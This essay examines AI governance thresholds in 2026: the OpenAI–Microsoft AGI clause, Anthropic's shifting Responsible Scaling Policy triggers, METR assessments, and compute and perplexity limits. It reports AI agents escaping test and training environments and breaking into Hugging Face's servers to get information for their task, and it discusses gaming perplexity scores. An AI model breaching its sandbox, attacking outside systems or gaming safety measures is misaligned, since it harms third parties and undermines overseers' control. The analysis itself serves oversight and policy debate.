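An explanation is a good reason to discount an event only if it removes what made the event alarming. People feared that a machine would cross a limit to complete a task. The instructions to practise hacking and the missing safeguards explain why the models were attacking something, and weak security explains how they got out. None of this explains why they chose to attack an outside company. According to OpenAI, they did so to obtain information they needed for their task, which is very close to what people had feared.

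An explanation can also be incomplete. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien complain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that the July incident turned out in August to be much worse than the first announcements implied. Anyone who dismissed it in July because its cause was understood relied on an account that later changed.

An event is not harmless just because it has become common. If each incident has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, one incident a year carries a 1 per cent risk and twenty a year carry about 18 per cent, even though nobody is surprised by the twentieth. Regular disclosure may make discounting easier, because readers see a new batch every month and stop paying attention. The batches also make incidents look more frequent than they are, since many of those published in the autumn happened in the spring.

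A long record without disaster is somewhat reassuring. If each incident had a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a company would get through nineteen unharmed only about 14 per cent of the time, so that figure is probably too high. But at 1 per cent it would do so 83 per cent of the time, so nineteen incidents are too few to tell a small risk from none. These calculations also assume that every incident is equally dangerous, but an agent that escapes next year will probably be more capable than those that escaped in May.

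## Thresholds meant to trigger safeguards

People set governance triggers to agree in advance on what counts as a warning sign, so that nobody has to decide in the middle of events whether to be alarmed. This works only if the condition stays fixed. Some triggers depend on the word AGI, others on a comparison with human staff, and others on particular feats or a number. They differ a great deal in how easily someone can change the judgment of whether the same system meets them.

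### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's 2018 charter had defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but that was not concrete enough for a business contract. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, the companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

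Profit is much easier to measure than general intelligence but is a poor sign of it. A company could earn $100 billion by selling a modest system to a billion people. A machine that matched people at everything might earn very little if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply.

Who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI mattered as much as how AGI was defined. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could make that decision, which gave it possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI therefore had a reason to set a low standard, while Microsoft had a reason to want a high one. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. According to OpenAI (2025), it would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights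 to OpenAI's research methods until that confirmation or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless of the panel's decision. The agreement provided a more neutral judge and made less depend on its decision, but the announcement did not specify a test for the panel to apply.

Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the condition on 27 April 2026. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Both Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read this phrase as the end of the AGI clause. When OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" just over four months later, no licence or payment between the two companies depended on whether he was right. The announcement therefore had fewer consequences, and OpenAI had one less reason to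 make it.

OpenAI's charter contains another trigger that depends on the term AGI. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical condition. It is sensible for the trigger to apply before AGI exists, but OpenAI decides whether a rival is close and whether it is safety-conscious. The company could avoid the commitment by raising its standard for AGI so that no rival seems close, or by lowering it so that its own systems already qualify and no rival can get there first.

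### Matching a junior researcher

AI companies have their own thresholds for when AI could do the work of AI researchers. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from 2023. According to the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for "the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work". Once a model crossed it, the company had to identify the most pressing risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own, and explain how it had reduced them.

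In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

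METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were badly framed, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. For example, programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from this model was very low, because evidence from after its release, including METR's own tests, supported that conclusion.

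Sixteen answers would be too few even if the questions had been good. If 16 randomly chosen employees all said the model could not replace a junior researcher, that would still be consistent with about one in six of their colleagues believing it could.

The survey had a deeper problem that a larger sample would not solve, which is that staff could judge a model against different versions of the job. Suppose that in 2024 a junior researcher's week consisted of ten tasks, eight of them writing code or running experiments and two interpreting results. A later model that can do all ten passes if staff have the 2024 job in mind. By then, though, the company's juniors spend two of their ten tasks on code and the other eight directing teams of AI agents and deciding which of their conflicting results to believe. The model can do the two coding tasks and three of the others, so staff who think of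 current juniors will honestly answer that it can do only half the job. If each new model changes the job again, no model may ever pass. Staff who remembered the old job as nothing but writing code would make the opposite mistake, and the company would start its precautions too early.

OpenAI guarded against part of this problem by using a dated baseline. Its Preparedness Framework is the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. That baseline stays the same when researchers' jobs change, but someone still has to estimate how much such an assistant would help. In August 2026 OpenAI judged that neither model in its GPT-5.6 update had reached that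 level.

### From the job to the pace of progress

Anthropic, by contrast, has moved its threshold away from a job and towards the speed of AI progress.

| Date | Anthropic's condition for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up the growth of AI capabilities |
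| February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | As before, but explicitly about the pace of AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | The pace must also be double the fastest earlier pace, so a steady pace does not count |

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold that a model can cross in two ways. The first is to become capable of replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. This is far more demanding than the 2025 wording, since a model could be able to replace every junior researcher but none of the senior ones. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI gave such help.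 It must also be plausible that AI caused much of the doubling.

A hypothetical company shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Its models used to improve by 10 points a year and improved by 15 this year. Its managers estimate that without AI the models would have improved by only 7, because good ideas are getting harder to find. Its researchers produce three times as much as before.

| Comparison | Ratio | Has it doubled? |
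|---|---|---|
| Researchers' output, now and before | 3.0 | Yes |
| Progress, with and without AI | 2.1 | Yes |
| Progress, now and at its earlier best | 1.5 | No |

Under the July wording, the company in this example has not crossed the threshold. Readers of the February version could have thought it had because, as Anthropic acknowledged, the wording could refer to researchers' productivity. Anthropic made the change because the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. If the overall pace of progress is steady, AI may only be making up for slowdowns elsewhere, and the steady pace may well continue. That is a good reason for the change, given the threshold's purpose. But AI accounts for more than half of this company's progress, so the company should worry about what a flawed or hostile model could do to later models, a danger Anthropic addresses under a separate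 threshold.

The April clarification also raised the threshold by more than it may seem. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. A model's ability grows with the computing used to train it and with better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing. In an illustration in Anthropic's policy, each contributes a factor of three a year, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, a factor of 81. If computing still triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

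Finding better algorithms also takes computing for experiments, which AI assistance does not add to. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and experimental computing matter equally:

progress on algorithms ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

With computing fixed, algorithmic progress triples only if labour rises ninefold. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic would need a tenfold rise today, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. On the same assumptions, making researchers four times as productive would double the pace of algorithmic progress but speed up overall progress by only 50%. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally, which nobody has established. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models, but such reports have been unreliable before.

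### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, kept the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) saw noticeably less confidence in this judgement than before, because the company's best tests on defined tasks had saturated. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

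On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Mythos 5.1, described the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Meanwhile, METR spent eleven weeks investigating inside the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

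METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

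People drew opposite conclusions from the same report. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In its filing to go public, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later it released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model did not cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision and wrote that such assessments are "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thought most of them turned out well.

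A range of 1.1 to 2.9 cannot show whether the true figure is above or below two, so the verdict depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2024 edition required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, and an estimate of 1.97 would clearly fail that requirement. In the July 2026 edition, the company considers the threshold met if it determines that one of the two conditions holds, and with an estimate this uncertain it can reasonably decline to make that determination. Changing the burden of proof can matter as much as changing the threshold, and readers are less likely to notice it.

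Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it concludes that the model has crossed this threshold. Once it applies that label, it must get outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. Its remaining promises to delay development also depend on the label. METR's investigation went ahead without the label, so the company sometimes does more than its policy requires.

### A share of the work and a rate of progress

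Companies also publish figures that seem relevant to the same question but measure something else. International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, when about 30,000 AI agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

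These reports can both be accurate. Anthropic measured who led the work, while Google DeepMind measured how fast its models improved, and a share of the work does not convert directly into speed. If AI did 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. For Anthropic to be going twice as fast, AI must also be helping people with the work they lead, or doing useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic's percentage also came from ratings by its own models, which had to judge what counts as leading.

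Google DeepMind's index could have stayed steady even if AI contributed substantially, because the company could have been relying on AI to keep up its old pace while progress became harder. Anthropic excluded this case in July. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. This is hard to reconcile with October's report, unless the situation had changed within weeks or he was counting a broader kind of help.

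### A cybersecurity threshold that a company declared reached

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold depends on what a model can do, not on a comparison with a job. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) paraphrases the "Critical" level as finding unknown vulnerabilities and exploiting well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In September, OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach that level. Astra had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during testing and run code of its choice on hardened web browsers.

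Because the model reached the threshold, OpenAI added safeguards, but it did not withhold the model. The public version refused requests for working demonstrations of attacks, while vetted defenders kept broader access. OpenAI also monitored every session in which the model used tools, and a severe alert would pause the session unless someone cleared the alert within thirty minutes. A "Critical" rating is also a kind of advertisement, and a company may find it easier to admit that it has reached a threshold if it can still release the product.

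Three months later, on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no deliberately planted weakness, and both models did original security research to get in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute said the result supported the "Critical" rating for both models.

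The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Someone who thinks a well-protected system must have people watching it could argue that neither model has met the definition. OpenAI did not use that argument, so in this case the vagueness of "well-protected" did not delay its precautions.

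Vagueness may have delayed safeguards earlier, however. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An internal model comparable with Sol led the attack. This is close to TechSpot's description of "Critical", but OpenAI gave no model that rating until September. The delay is defensible, because Hugging Face's servers may have been less well protected than the definition requires, and Sol's later failures in the British test suggest that it was weaker than Astra. But the case shows that even when a threshold is defined by feats, someone has to judge whether a particular feat counts.

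A test result can trigger safeguards only if someone has decided beforehand which result would do so. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic did not do this for its biology tests of Mythos 5.2. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Experts who graded harmless stand-in projects estimated that reproducing them without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no project scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but asked what higher number would have.

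### Limits on computing

Legislators have mostly preferred quantities that are hard to reinterpret. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though its developer can show otherwise. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also contained computing thresholds, which would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone declared that AGI had been reached.

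A company can count operations before it finishes training a model, and the total doesn't depend on how people define intelligence. But the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the rate for algorithms in Anthropic's illustration. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, a model of the same ability would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. The last figure is below both the European and the Californian limits.

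On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That puts them below California's threshold for a frontier model, though they may exceed Europe's. He also said that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders cannot easily tell which models exceed a limit without the company's records. Anthropic had suggested in its June proposal that the law might eventually need a threshold based on capabilities. Such a threshold would cover capable models however little compute they took to train, but it would revive disputes about what a model can do.

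A fixed limit on computing therefore fails in a different way from the word AGI. It can still be applied clearly and consistently, but it gradually stops separating dangerous models from harmless ones, as the same number comes to represent a higher standard.

### Limits on perplexity

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed at the end of November that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They suggested perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", as a shared measure.

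Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every possible next word. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a junior researcher. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 to four successive words in a text. The product is 1/256, so the model's perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

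Kaplan offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model much better at them without improving its text prediction. A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its model this way. It could also train a model to predict ordinary text slightly worse while keeping nearly all of its useful abilities. Like training on a benchmark's answers, both methods would make the score misleading, though here the company would want a worse score.

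These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but weaker if companies use it alongside other measures, because a large improvement in perplexity would still be informative when it appeared. OpenAI has said that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but not where it should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The limit would be a precise number, but choosing it would take the same kind of judgement that other thresholds require.

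### Revising thresholds and binding them in advance

Every threshold here was at least partly wrong when it was written, which is a strong argument for allowing revisions. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, would have triggered stronger safeguards when a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later the company decided that these abilities, at the level it had chosen, did not need such safeguards, and made them a reason for further testing instead. It also dropped the tests it had specified in advance, because they might miss new dangers or give warnings too early. Revisions can also tighten a policy. Anthropic added its threshold for AI research in 2024, and in February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although it had judged that no threshold required one.

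The best argument for binding thresholds is that a company will most want to revise one when it is about to cross it. Obeying a threshold is easy while the company's models are far from it. When a model gets close, the company may have to delay a profitable product, and its staff will have spent months learning what is wrong with the old wording. Their criticisms may be right, but the company would have a reason to look for flaws either way.

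Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the clearest test of these arguments. In 2024 the company had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". An earlier edition allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The new version separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It reasoned that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and ability to do safety research.

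Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither case is likely to arise soon. In September, Astra beat Claude models on some tests and trailed them on others, so nobody had a clear lead, and one careless competitor is enough to rule out the second case. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

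The reasoning about competitors is coherent, and pointing to the promise it replaced doesn't refute it. A unilateral pause could make the world less safe if the leading developer is also the most careful one. But any company can make the same argument, including a careless one, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The rewrite came two weeks after the company said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating junior researchers. The change fails the timing test, so the company's reasons deserve closer scrutiny than they would have needed in 2023, although the closeness of the dates does not show that one event caused the other.

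Constantin relays OpenAI's statement that it suspended work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent got out of a training environment. The pause was a response to an incident and apparently short, so it doesn't show that a company could stop alone for a year, but it does show that competition doesn't make every pause impossible.

Binding promises do not guarantee that the safeguards work, either. Anthropic put safeguards in place to prevent help with known chemical and biological weapons, but ai.rud.is reports that the company disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in its automatic filters that it had not noticed earlier. Outsiders therefore need to be able to check the safeguards as well as the threshold.

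Anthropic openly revises its safety roadmap, a public list of goals that it does not treat as firm commitments. Anthropic (2026) records that it moved one security deadline from May to September, finished ahead of schedule a project on testing its own defences, and retired a goal about keeping its models' behaviour in line with their written principles. Readers can judge each change because they can see the old version. Anthropic also forecasts in the roadmap that its systems might fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". METR's estimate for October suggests that this date was, if anything, slightly late.

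Companies could revise their thresholds and still keep their commitments by judging each current model under both the old and the new wording and publishing both results, as Cognition did when it ran the same models on two versions of its programming test. They could also apply tighter rules immediately and delay looser ones until the next generation of models. Anthropic already publishes each change to its policy, which its board must approve. If it had also judged its mid-July models under April's wording, readers would know whether the 8 July revision changed the result for the models that METR thought might have crossed the threshold.
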